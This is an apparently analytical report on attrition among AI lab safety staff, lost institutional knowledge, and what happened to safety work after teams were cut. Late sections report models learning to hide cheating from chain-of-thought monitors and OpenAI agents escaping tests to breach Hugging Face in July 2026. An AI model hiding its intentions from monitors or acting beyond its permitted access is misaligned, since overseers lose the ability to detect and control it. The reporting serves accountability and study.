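SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Larger companies have more people who could leave, but that explains only part of the imbalance. If OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic 300, as Pasricha reported, and staff at both were equally willing to switch, about 2.6 people would move to Anthropic for each one who moved to OpenAI. The actual ratio of 8 to 1 was about three times as large.

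### Why a hiring ratio is not a retention rate

In August 2026, Zeki Data, a British data company, studied a narrower group of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies (Nolan 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Zeki also used public information, so it may have missed some people.

In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 of these specialists for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The ratio depends on hiring as well as on departures, so these figures do not show that Anthropic is seven times better than Meta at keeping people.

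Suppose a lab starts the year with *H* people. Its yearly attrition is *a* and its yearly growth is *g*, both as shares of *H*. The lab loses *aH* people and ends the year with *gH* more than it had, so it must have hired (*g* + *a*)*H*. Dividing the hires by the departures gives:

ratio = (*g* + *a*) / *a* = 1 + *g*/*a*

A lab that loses 10% of its staff a year hires 16 people for every one who leaves if it grows 150% a year, and 3 if it grows 20%.

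Rearranging the formula as *a* = *g* / (ratio − 1) gives an estimate of a lab's attrition from its growth. Zeki put the yearly growth in technical staff at roughly 152% for Anthropic, 97% for OpenAI and 27% for DeepMind. Attrition then comes to about 7% at Anthropic (152 ÷ 21) and 21% at OpenAI (97 ÷ 4.7).

These estimates are rough because the growth rates appear to be averages since 2022, while the ratios for Anthropic and OpenAI cover only 2025. The year used for the ratio can make a large difference. DeepMind's average growth implies attrition of about 2% with the 2023 ratio and 27% with the 2026 ratio.

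| | Yearly attrition, from two-year retention | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in technical staff | Yearly attrition, from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11% | 22 (2025) | 152% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 12 (2023), 2 (2026) | 27% | 2% or 27% |
| OpenAI | 18% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 21% |
| Meta | 20% | 3 (2025) | – | – |

The last column also overstates attrition at fast-growing labs, because it divides a whole year's leavers by the headcount in January. OpenAI's technical staff nearly doubled in a typical year, so some of the leavers had probably joined only months before. Measured against the year's average headcount, attrition would be about 14% at OpenAI and 4% at Anthropic. By either method, people appear to leave OpenAI considerably faster than they leave Anthropic.

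DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures could have fallen from 12 to 2 without any rise in attrition. If 12% of its staff left every year, the ratio would have fallen that far if growth slowed from 132% a year to 12%. The starting figure may also be unusually high, because Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind in April 2023, and Brain researchers who updated their profiles that spring could have looked like new hires. Weaker hiring probably explains part of the fall, since DeepMind's share of these hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa dropped from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26.

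Zeki reported that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in language models and *multimodal* systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. Specialists in these areas made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year but only 15.6% of those who joined. But if DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. It would then have ended the year with more of them, though the new ones would have known less about DeepMind's own models. A safety team can also grow while losing the people who remember why it chose a particular threshold.

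Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The remaining 40% were spread across governments, universities, non-profits, start-ups and other companies. This supports the view that leavers spread knowledge, but most of it went to three rival labs.

### Counts of long-term safety staff at OpenAI

Safety staff are hard to pick out in data like these. Ines, the hypothetical evaluator, and the engineer who trains the model she tests might both describe themselves online as a "member of technical staff". Zeki also excluded managers, executives and non-technical staff, so its figures would leave out the head of a safety team and someone whose job is to write the safety framework.

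The best-known count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August. Kokotajlo said they had not coordinated their departures and were "individually giving up". Goldman named ten others who had left. Including Kokotajlo, that accounts for 11 of the roughly 14 departures, so the estimate doesn't depend on his word alone.

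Kokotajlo described a steady exodus during 2024. If all 30 people in the group were still at OpenAI in January, 14 of them left in about eight months. At the 18% a year that SignalFire's figures imply for OpenAI, about four would have left. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. A modest error in the count wouldn't explain it either. If Kokotajlo had overlooked five people who stayed, the loss would still be 14 out of 35.

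The 14 departures were related. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team within days of losing its two leaders, and people are more likely to leave when their colleagues do. So the count is strong evidence that OpenAI's long-term safety staff left unusually fast in 2024, but weak evidence about safety staff in other years or at other labs. The count also excludes people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models. Some of the 16 who stayed had moved to other teams, where OpenAI let them work on similar projects.

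Meanwhile, OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in late 2023 to about 1,700 a year later. Together, the departures and this growth reduced Kokotajlo's original group from roughly one employee in 26 to one in 106. OpenAI may have hired other people who shared the group's concerns, but the members who remained had far more colleagues to persuade.

More recent evidence mostly concerns leaders. By October 2026 the people who had led Superalignment, Mission Alignment and OpenAI's safety systems group had all resigned. Senior people in other jobs leave OpenAI too, so the pattern is not limited to safety. Fortune (2024) reported that only three of OpenAI's original team of 11 remained in September 2024.

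DeepMind's AlphaFold2 team, which built an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, provides a comparison from outside safety. According to Zeki, 13 of the 29 authors on its 2021 paper had left by August 2026. Nolan called these losses heavy, and the share who left is almost the same as in Kokotajlo's group. But the AlphaFold2 authors left over about five years, or 11% a year, which is about the rate expected from SignalFire's figures for any group of DeepMind employees.

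### What a fair comparison would need

An outsider could use author lists to compare how often safety staff and other researchers leave the same lab. One list would name everyone who wrote the lab's safety papers in a given year, and the other would name everyone who wrote its papers on building better models that year. The outsider would need to complete both lists before checking who has left. A list of departures drawn from news reports would include too many safety researchers, because journalists are more likely to write about a safety researcher's resignation than about an ordinary engineer's.

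The researcher should also match each safety author with a non-safety author of similar seniority who joined at around the same time, then follow both for the same period. This is because people who joined last year may leave at a different rate from people who joined five years ago, and rival labs make their largest offers to a small number of star researchers.

Resignations, layoffs, dismissals and reassignments should be counted separately, because attrition figures leave out moves such as Google's transfer of responsibility staff out of DeepMind. Researchers who don't work on safety are reassigned too. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that within a year DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold2 paper, some of them to Gemini projects. Someone who studied only safety staff might wrongly conclude that Google had singled them out.

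The small size of safety teams is the hardest problem to avoid. Suppose a lab has 50 safety staff and a normal attrition rate of 18%. It should expect to lose nine of them in a year, but chance could easily make that four or fourteen. If safety staff really left at 1.5 times the rate of everyone else, the lab would expect to lose 13 or 14, which could also happen by chance at the normal rate. To detect a difference of that size reliably, a researcher would need about 160 person-years of data on safety staff, such as roughly three years at this lab or one year at several labs.

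The labs could compare attrition among safety staff and other researchers much more easily. They know who works on safety, when each person joined and whether they resigned or lost their job. A lab could publish yearly attrition figures for both groups without revealing technical secrets.

### Why people stay or leave

Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because Meta and Microsoft were offering large amounts of cash, and because OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before going public. They also cited falling morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. None of these reasons applies only to safety staff, so a lab could lose half its safety team without having neglected safety.

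Shares can draw people to a lab and keep them there. Companies usually hand them over in instalments, and an employee who leaves early loses the rest. Suppose a lab promises Ines shares worth $4 million, in equal parts over four years. If she leaves after one year, she gives up $3 million, or $9 million if the share price has tripled by then. This may explain some of Anthropic's high retention, because its value rose very quickly. So a low attrition rate doesn't prove that safety staff are content with how the lab treats their work.

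Restrictions on publishing probably affect safety staff more than most other staff. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products became harder to publish. Much safety research consists of finding such weaknesses, and people who can't publish have less to show a future employer. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

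Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that DeepMind's hiring ratio worsened as these rules became stricter. The timing is only weak evidence that the rules drove people out, since rivals' offers were also growing. But Kokotajlo described something similar at OpenAI, a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. He said the communications and lobbying staff had more and more influence over what was appropriate to publish.

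Many people also choose a lab for its mission. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". SignalFire credits Anthropic's retention partly to the autonomy it gives researchers and its tolerance for unconventional thinkers. That is plausible, but SignalFire did not test it against simpler explanations, such as the rising value of Anthropic's shares.

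Commitment to a mission could make safety staff unusually loyal at one lab and unusually likely to leave another. If a lab closes a safety team, someone who joined to prevent a catastrophe might decide to leave, while an engineer who mainly wants interesting work and good pay may hardly notice. If many safety staff joined for that reason, their attrition will vary more between labs than other people's does, and an industry average would hide this variation.

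### Anthropic's staff before and after its share listing

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had to disclose a good deal about its staff in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for investors, which it filed on October 26. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). At least 82% of the staff had therefore joined within the previous 21 months, and more if any of the original 940 had left.

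EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median Anthropic employee had been there for about nine months. Kedrosky attributed this to fast hiring, and growth alone could explain it. A company that grew steadily from 940 to 5,300 people in 21 months would have doubled about every eight months, so about half its staff would have been there for less than eight months even if no one had resigned.

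Such fast growth makes the company-wide attrition rate a poor warning sign. If 100 of the people who were at Anthropic in 2024 resigned in one month, the company would lose less than 2% of its staff, but more than a tenth of those who had worked there long enough to remember why it made its pre-2025 safety decisions.

Anthropic pays its employees heavily in shares. Its personnel expenses reached $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of the increase from a year earlier was in share-based pay, which rose by $1.9 billion, while cash pay rose by $510 million. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that each employee costs over $100,000 a month, but this figure appears to include shares as well as wages.

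Anthropic's listing on November 19 gave staff a new reason to think about leaving. Employees held a reported $232 billion in shares (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of about $44 million each, though someone who joined in 2022 probably has far more than someone who joined last summer. Palazzolo raised the possibility of departures the same day in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*

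Some staff will probably leave now that Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, but two weeks of trading is too short a time to tell. People who can sell their shares no longer have to stay until a listing makes them rich, and safety staff who disagree with the company can better afford to resign. Those still waiting for most of their shares have a strong reason to stay, unless the price falls sharply. It slipped below the $83 IPO price within five days, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. A small fall matters little to early employees but could disappoint recent recruits, who joined when the company was already very valuable.

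Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly worried before the listing that AI workers were putting money ahead of the mission. The company began asking job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). The question may put off a few people who care only about money, but most candidates can guess the answer Anthropic wants. By late November, Nolan described a culture clash at the company involving "IPO hopefuls" as well as true believers.

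The prospectus also warns investors that Anthropic depends on particular people and on its own AI. The risks include damage to Amodei's reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic disclosed that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that their misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. A lab that uses AI this way may need fewer people to run routine tests. But it becomes more dependent on the few who can tell when a model's safety research is wrong, and their resignations would hardly change its attrition rate.

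## What knowledge is lost when people leave

The damage done when people leave an organisation depends on what they knew, but attrition figures only show how many left. Nobody has measured this loss of knowledge at an AI lab. Economists have come closest to measuring it in shipyards, aircraft factories and ambulance services, where they can check whether work becomes slower or more expensive after an interruption or a series of departures.

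### How quickly organisations forget

Economists call the loss of working knowledge over time *organisational forgetting* and usually model it with one equation:

*K*ₜ = λ*K*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ

Here *K*ₜ is what the organisation knows this month, λ is the share of last month's knowledge that it retains, and *q*ₜ is what it has learned this month. A lab that retains 95% a month and learns nothing new would have 54% (0.95¹²) of its original knowledge after a year. If it instead keeps learning at a steady pace, its knowledge levels off at 20 months' worth of learning (1 ÷ 0.05). If it retains only 85% a month, its knowledge levels off at less than seven months' worth.

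Researchers can't observe knowledge directly, so they infer it from production records. A shipyard usually needs fewer hours per ship as it builds more of them. If the yard kept everything it learned, experience from a ship built three years ago would help as much today as experience from one built last month. If recent output predicts the yard's speed better than total output does, the yard has probably lost some of that knowledge.

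Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied American shipyards of the Second World War in 1990. They concluded that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their knowledge a month, according to a summary quoted by kingcnut in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, returned to the original records in the National Archives, allowed for changes in the mix of ships, and found much less forgetting, possibly none.

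C. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) estimated that Lockheed lost about 39% of its experience a year while producing the L-1011 airliner. Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski later disputed this, as Clement (2011) reported in *Is forgetting a problem?* Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer, and knew that building an aircraft could become more expensive for other reasons. Parts ran short, and airlines with grounded planes sometimes demanded parts from unfinished ones. Once the three economists accounted for such disruptions, forgetting played a much smaller role.

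| Study | Setting | Knowledge retained | Left after a year with no new learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Wartime shipyards | 75–85% a month | 3–14% |
| Thompson, as quoted by kingcnut | Wartime shipyards | 94–97% a month | 48–69% |
| Benkard | Lockheed airliners | About 96% a month | 61% |
| David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* | Mississippi ambulances | 70% a quarter | 24% |

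Kleiner and his colleagues also compared costs before and after strikes. Costs rose slightly, then quickly returned to normal. But the strikers came back, and managers had worked on the production line in the meantime. This is good evidence that a factory can survive an interruption, but we can learn little from it about what happens when experienced people leave for good.

### How much of the loss comes from departures

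The shipyard and aircraft studies used figures for whole companies, so they could not separate the effect of people forgetting from the effect of people leaving. David and Brachet separated the two by tracking individual paramedics. They built each paramedic's history from about 613,000 ambulance runs for injuries between 1991 and 2005. For the last five of those years, they measured the minutes between the alarm and the patient's arrival at hospital. Ambulance services send the nearest available crew, so experienced paramedics did not systematically get easier cases.

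Each quarter, the company kept 77% of the value of past experience from paramedics who stayed, but only 37% from those who left. If those rates held for a year, it would keep about 35% of the value for those who stayed and 2% for those who left. Departures accounted for about 62% of the forgetting, and the fading skills of people who stayed accounted for the rest.

But the practical effect was small. A paramedic with 50% more experience saved roughly 40 seconds on a journey that averaged 36 minutes. An evaluator's inexperience could do more harm if it led a lab to release a dangerous model, but the ambulance study can't show how often that would happen.

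David and Brachet also added each company's hiring and departure rates to their calculations. Their estimates hardly changed, probably because these rates don't show whether a company lost a veteran or a beginner.

People who stay can lose their skills too if they stop practising. *Physician Learning and Forgetting* examined US military doctors, whose deployments interrupt their normal practice more or less at random. In the first two months after surgeons returned, their patients were 48% more likely to be readmitted to hospital. Surgeons regained their usual standard within six months. Obstetricians performed more caesarean sections for up to nine months, which the researchers took as a sign that their judgement had changed. So if Ines, the hypothetical evaluator, spends a year on product work, her lab should not expect her to run the biology test as well as before on her first day back.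 But she will probably regain her skills much faster than a newcomer could learn the job.

### What the written instructions leave out

Know-how is especially hard to replace when nobody has written it down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the historical record and bomb designers' recollections that designers relied heavily on tacit knowledge. They argued that if all design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A country could build them again but would have to rediscover much of the craft.

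MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the first atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Experts can therefore misjudge how much know-how a task requires, and so can a manager who reads a well-written testing manual and decides that anyone could follow it.

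The United States had trouble remaking Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. It produced Fogbank in the 1980s and later closed the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the weapons, began planning to make more. By then it had few records of the process, and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the trouble with Fogbank cost $69 million.

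The loss of experts was only part of the cause. NNSA had identified the risk at the start and planned to practise for two years in a new plant, run trials in a small pilot plant and work on a substitute. But it opened the new plant a year late, ran fewer trials than planned and put off the substitute until 2007. GAO pointed out that the late opening matched the programme's delay almost exactly. Only $22 million of the $69 million went on solving the production problems, and the rest paid for the substitute and for keeping an assembly plant ready.

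NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make FOGBANK but conceded that the loss of experienced staff had complicated the work, in a reply reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009).

Historical records were not enough to reproduce Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. Staff used them to rebuild the process, but the new Fogbank was purer than the old, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which summarises an article from Los Alamos. The warheads needed one of the old impurities, so NNSA had to change the process to restore it. The original workers may not have known that the impurity mattered. If so, interviewing them before they retired would not have helped, although keeping a small production line running might have.

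A similar accident could happen with a safety test. Suppose a bug has always made Ines's grading program ignore the last line of each answer. After she leaves, her successor fixes the bug, and every score rises by five points. The new scores are more accurate, but the lab can't compare them with earlier models' scores or with an alarm threshold Ines set using the faulty program. The successor could catch this by rerunning the test on an old model whose score the lab knows.

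### When departures do less harm

In organisations of all kinds, higher turnover is associated with slightly worse performance. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Park and Shaw, 2013) combined results from 110 independent samples and found a correlation of −0.15, which means turnover accounts for about 2% of the differences in performance. Some of this correlation may arise because people tend to leave organisations that are already doing badly.

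The correlation was −0.17 for layoffs, −0.15 for resignations and close to zero for dismissals. Employers probably dismiss many people whose work is poor, which would offset the harm of losing them. The near-zero correlation is less reassuring when a lab dismisses a safety researcher for an alleged leak, since that person may have been very good at the job.

Clear roles and routines also seem to reduce the harm from turnover. In *Organizational Learning and Forgetting*, Rao and Argote (2006) had small groups fold paper products over several rounds and replaced members of some groups between rounds. Turnover did less harm to groups with defined roles and set procedures, because a newcomer could take over a known job. Ines's lab could define roles and procedures for the routine parts of her test, such as loading the model and checking the settings. The results apply less to how she notices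 that something looks wrong, because nobody can write a complete procedure for a problem that hasn't occurred yet.

### How many people know each procedure

Software engineers use a rough measure called the *truck factor* to describe how much a project depends on a few people. It is the smallest number of developers whose sudden loss would leave the project in serious trouble. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) estimated it from records of who wrote each file, removing the main authors one by one until more than half the files had no author left. In 65% of 133 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, this took no more than two people.

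A project can survive losing those people. A 2019 follow-up study of 1,932 popular projects found that 16% had at some point lost all the developers they depended on. Of these, 41% survived because others took over. Many were open projects, where any volunteer could read the code and step in. An evaluation team has far fewer possible successors, because few people are allowed to see a lab's tests for biological weapons.

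The same reasoning applies to a safety team. If ten evaluators look after twenty test procedures and four evaluators leave at random, the team loses every procedure known only to people who left.

| People who know each procedure | Chance of losing any one procedure | Procedures lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4/10 = 40% | 8 |
| Two | 4/10 × 3/9 = 13% | 2.7 |
| Three | 4/10 × 3/9 × 2/8 = 3% | 0.7 |

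Teaching each procedure to a second person prevents two thirds of the loss. Adding a third person helps much less, and the lab might reasonably decide it isn't worth the time for most tests.

Real departures are usually worse, because close colleagues often leave together. Seven people left OpenAI at the same time to found Anthropic, and Superalignment lost both its leaders in one week. Suppose the ten evaluators work in five pairs, and both members of each pair know four procedures that nobody else knows. If two whole pairs leave for a rival, the team loses eight procedures, as many as if it had never trained any backups.

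A lab can reduce this risk by choosing the second person from a different pair. If the same two pairs then leave, the team loses only the procedures known by one person from each pair and no one else, which is two on average if the lab has spread the backups evenly. This is less convenient because the biology tester's natural backup is the colleague at the next desk who already understands biology. But that colleague is also the most likely to follow her to a new employer. Groysberg's star analysts did better at a new bank if they brought colleagues along, so leavers have good reason to recruit their old team.

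Experienced people are also more likely to leave, because a rival is more likely to approach someone who can run six tests than a recent hire. This would make the average number of procedures lost higher than in the table, even if nobody left as part of a group.

### What records and AI assistants can replace

Ines's written records and code stay at the lab when she leaves, but they gradually go out of date. If the lab changes how its models use tools, her program may no longer run, and her successor may not know which parts are safe to change. Shared code stays current for longer because several people use and repair it. If only Ines ran a script, it can be out of date for months before anyone notices.

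A handover can pass on a departing employee's contacts and some of her tacit knowledge, unless the lab cuts off her access at once, as Meta did with some staff. Even a good handover can't transfer the trust she has earned. Her manager can tell the launch team to take her successor's warnings just as seriously, but the team will probably wait to see whether the first few are right.

AI assistants could help most with the records. An assistant can search years of messages and code for the reason behind a threshold. It can also read every transcript from a test in the time Ines needed for a few, and it can do this for every test, which she could not. A good one might well have spotted the length limit that made a dangerous model look safe.

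The main limitation of using AI to recover lost knowledge is that it can't search for what nobody recorded. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, allowing AI on a random selection. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. One likely reason was that the developers knew things about their projects that the AI couldn't learn from the files. Today's models are far more capable, so the slowdown figure is out of date. But even a better model can only recover an unwritten reason by inferring it from other evidence.

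A lab can sometimes recover lost knowledge without the people who left. Wen and colleagues had nine AI agents work on weak-to-strong training, and the agents found much better methods than two researchers had, without an earlier team's knowledge to guide them. They could score each attempt and learn quickly from failure. A lab could use agents in the same way to rebuild a lost test if it still had a reliable way to tell a good test from a bad one. It often has no such way for catastrophic risks, because nobody can check a bioweapons test against a real attack.

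The AI assistant that explains an old safety test may be closely related to the model the lab is testing, a problem software teams mostly don't have. If the last person who understood the test has left, nobody can easily tell whether the explanation is wrong.

### The case for some turnover

David and Brachet point out that departures do less harm when technology changes quickly, because the leavers' experience would have lost its value anyway. This applies strongly to AI safety, where a multiple-choice biology test may be very informative about one generation of models and almost useless for the next, whose models all score near the maximum. Someone who spent three years perfecting that test may also be slow to give it up. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework likewise made some of its evaluators' expertise less useful to the company.

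Newcomers can bring ideas that a settled team lacks. James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) describes a computer simulation in which members of an organisation gradually adopted its shared beliefs, while the organisation learned from its best-informed members. Moderate turnover improved the organisation's knowledge. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but more of what they knew was new to the organisation. When the simulated world kept changing, the beliefs of an organisation with no turnover became increasingly outdated.

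March's simulation leaves out much of what a lab loses, because its members can leave without taking a test or a working relationship with them. The benefit of turnover also depends on hiring replacements, which a lab doesn't do when it cuts the positions. And Ines's knowledge goes out of date at different rates. Her threshold may be useless after two generations of models, but her habit of distrusting a surprisingly low score should be useful for much longer.

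A lab can replace its staff without losing what they know if the departures are far enough apart. Suppose the four evaluators leave one at a time, and after each departure the team teaches a second person every procedure that only one person still knows. The team then loses none of the procedures that two people knew at the start. If all four leave on the same day, it loses 2.7 of those procedures on average, or eight if the four are two pairs who shared all their work.

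## What happened to safety work after teams were cut or moved

Some popular explanations of recent failures at the labs cannot be right, because people tend to blame whichever departure was last in the news, even when it came after the failure. It is harder to tell whether staff losses a year or two earlier contributed.

### The research that Superalignment left behind

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, but the team's papers kept appearing. In June the company published a method for identifying individual concepts inside GPT-4, with Sutskever and Leike among the authors. It also published a paper on training a model to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. Both were part of the team's original plan, which called for ways to detect bad behaviour inside a model and for AI systems that could help with grading. But the researchers must have done most of this work before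 the closure, so the papers are weak evidence that the programme survived.

Better evidence comes from a March 2025 paper in which OpenAI researchers found that one model could catch another cheating by reading its *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem. They also found that penalising the model for thinking about cheating could teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating. Two of the researchers, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, had worked on Superalignment's weak-to-strong paper. Another, Aleksander Madry, had been moved out of preparedness by OpenAI the year before. In August 2026 OpenAI began using chain-of-thought monitors in all work where its Astra model acts as an agent, including training and tests.

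Some people continued to do useful safety research at OpenAI after their teams closed or they changed jobs, as the second view predicts. Leike took the weak-to-strong work and the plan for an automated alignment researcher to Anthropic. OpenAI mostly kept the research that helps with models it is already building, while Anthropic took over much of the work on superintelligence. Nobody can tell how much further the original team would have got with the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

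### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a much more capable model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

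Automation could make up for some of the lost time. To find in one week what used to take two months, testers would have to work about nine times as fast. Software can easily run a fixed list of questions that fast, but an expert probing a model for unexpected abilities can't speed up nearly as much.

OpenAI began rushing its tests before the 2024 departures of safety staff. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main tests of GPT-4o into a single week before its launch on May 13, 2024. Leike resigned later that week, and OpenAI then closed his team, Superalignment, which hadn't run pre-launch tests. Commercial pressure could explain both the rushed tests and the resignations, though later departures may have made that pressure harder to resist.

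OpenAI also tested at least one later model with considerable care. Before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to find out what a malicious user might achieve. METR (2025) reviewed their methods and sent 17 recommendations to the researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI set narrow limits on the review and had the right to approve METR's account of it. It also had a special reason to be careful, since a company can't recall weights that people have downloaded. But more than a year after Superalignment closed, OpenAI evidently still had people who could design a demanding test.

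### Late and missing system cards

OpenAI's publication of system cards has been uneven rather than in steady decline. It published the card for GPT-4o almost three months after the launch. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, arguing that the model was not at the frontier. But o3, released two days later, had a card on launch day, and so did GPT-5 that August.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, although anyone could use it. Pichai had moved responsible AI staff into DeepMind almost a year earlier, but the move had not made Google publish its safety reports on time.

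At xAI, the worst lapse came before the safety leaders left. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without safety documentation, even though it had found dangerous capabilities, according to Longterm Wiki's *Lab Safety Culture*. It published a model card in August. Norman Mu later credited his team with xAI's first model cards, which suggests that a fairly new safety team was correcting the problem. If xAI's reports get worse now that Mu and his colleagues have left, that will be stronger evidence that losing safety staff harms safety work than the missing Grok 4 card, because the decline will have come after they left.

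### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has a panel of outside experts grade the labs on matters such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The first three editions of the grades cover one year.

| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
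| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C |
| xAI | D- | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

In the year after OpenAI closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, its grade rose more than any other company's except Meta's. Meta kept its D in the winter edition, which came out less than two months after the company cut 600 AI jobs and more than 100 risk reviewers. The grades therefore don't support the claim that safety work got worse after these cuts.

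The grades don't refute it either. The institute published its first edition after OpenAI had closed both teams, so there is no earlier grade to compare. The criteria also changed between editions. The experts mainly judge what a company publishes or discloses in a questionnaire, which favours good paperwork. For example, OpenAI got credit in 2025 for publishing its whistleblowing policy, while losing an evaluator like Ines would hardly affect its grade. Longterm Wiki reports that every company got a D or an F in the winter edition on plans for controlling very powerful AI, the subject closest to Superalignment's work.

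### The Grok image scandal

From late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X used Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, mostly women but also some children. Regulators in several countries were investigating by mid-January, and X restricted the feature that month. Jimmy Ba and Tony Wu announced in February that they were leaving xAI. Because the scandal came first, their departures can't have caused it, but it may have been one reason they left.

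The timing is less clear for xAI's safety leaders. CNN reported in early January that Mu and Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, had already announced their departures. The lack of a head of product safety could have slowed xAI's response once the images began to spread. But xAI had offered a "spicy" setting for sexual content in its image generator since August 2025, when both men still worked there. CNN also reported that Musk had complained to staff about restrictions on the generator.

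Musk's attitude could therefore have caused both the weak safeguards and the resignations. Devin Kim's lawsuit fits this explanation. If his claims are right, somebody at xAI saw problems coming and the company chose not to listen.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, before the reported end of the Preparedness team, though many reports mention the two together. The dates below come mainly from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

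| 2026 | Warnings and events | Changes among safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| February | | OpenAI disbands Mission Alignment |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent reach the internet without permission | |
| June 27 | Staff look into an alert and let the test continue | |
| July 5 | A fault leads OpenAI to open a security incident | |
| July 8–13 | The main events take place | News breaks that the head of safety systems is leaving and that safety will merge with research |
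| July 20–21 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible and says so publicly | |
| End of July | | The Preparedness team closes, according to the Financial Times |

The July merger can't have caused the missed warnings of May and June. At most, it distracted people in the week when they most needed to be alert. OpenAI took about a week to discover what its agents had done, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. A safety group that had just lost its leader might well respond slowly, but there is no direct evidence that this happened.

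#### Whether earlier losses could have mattered

By July 2026 OpenAI had lost the leaders of Superalignment, two heads of preparedness and many of its long-term safety researchers. Some of them might have insisted on closing the gaps in the company's monitoring, especially those whose team existed to prepare for uncontrollable AI.

Some people who still worked at OpenAI objected. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times investigation based on internal emails. Months before the incident, two employees told top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models would come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

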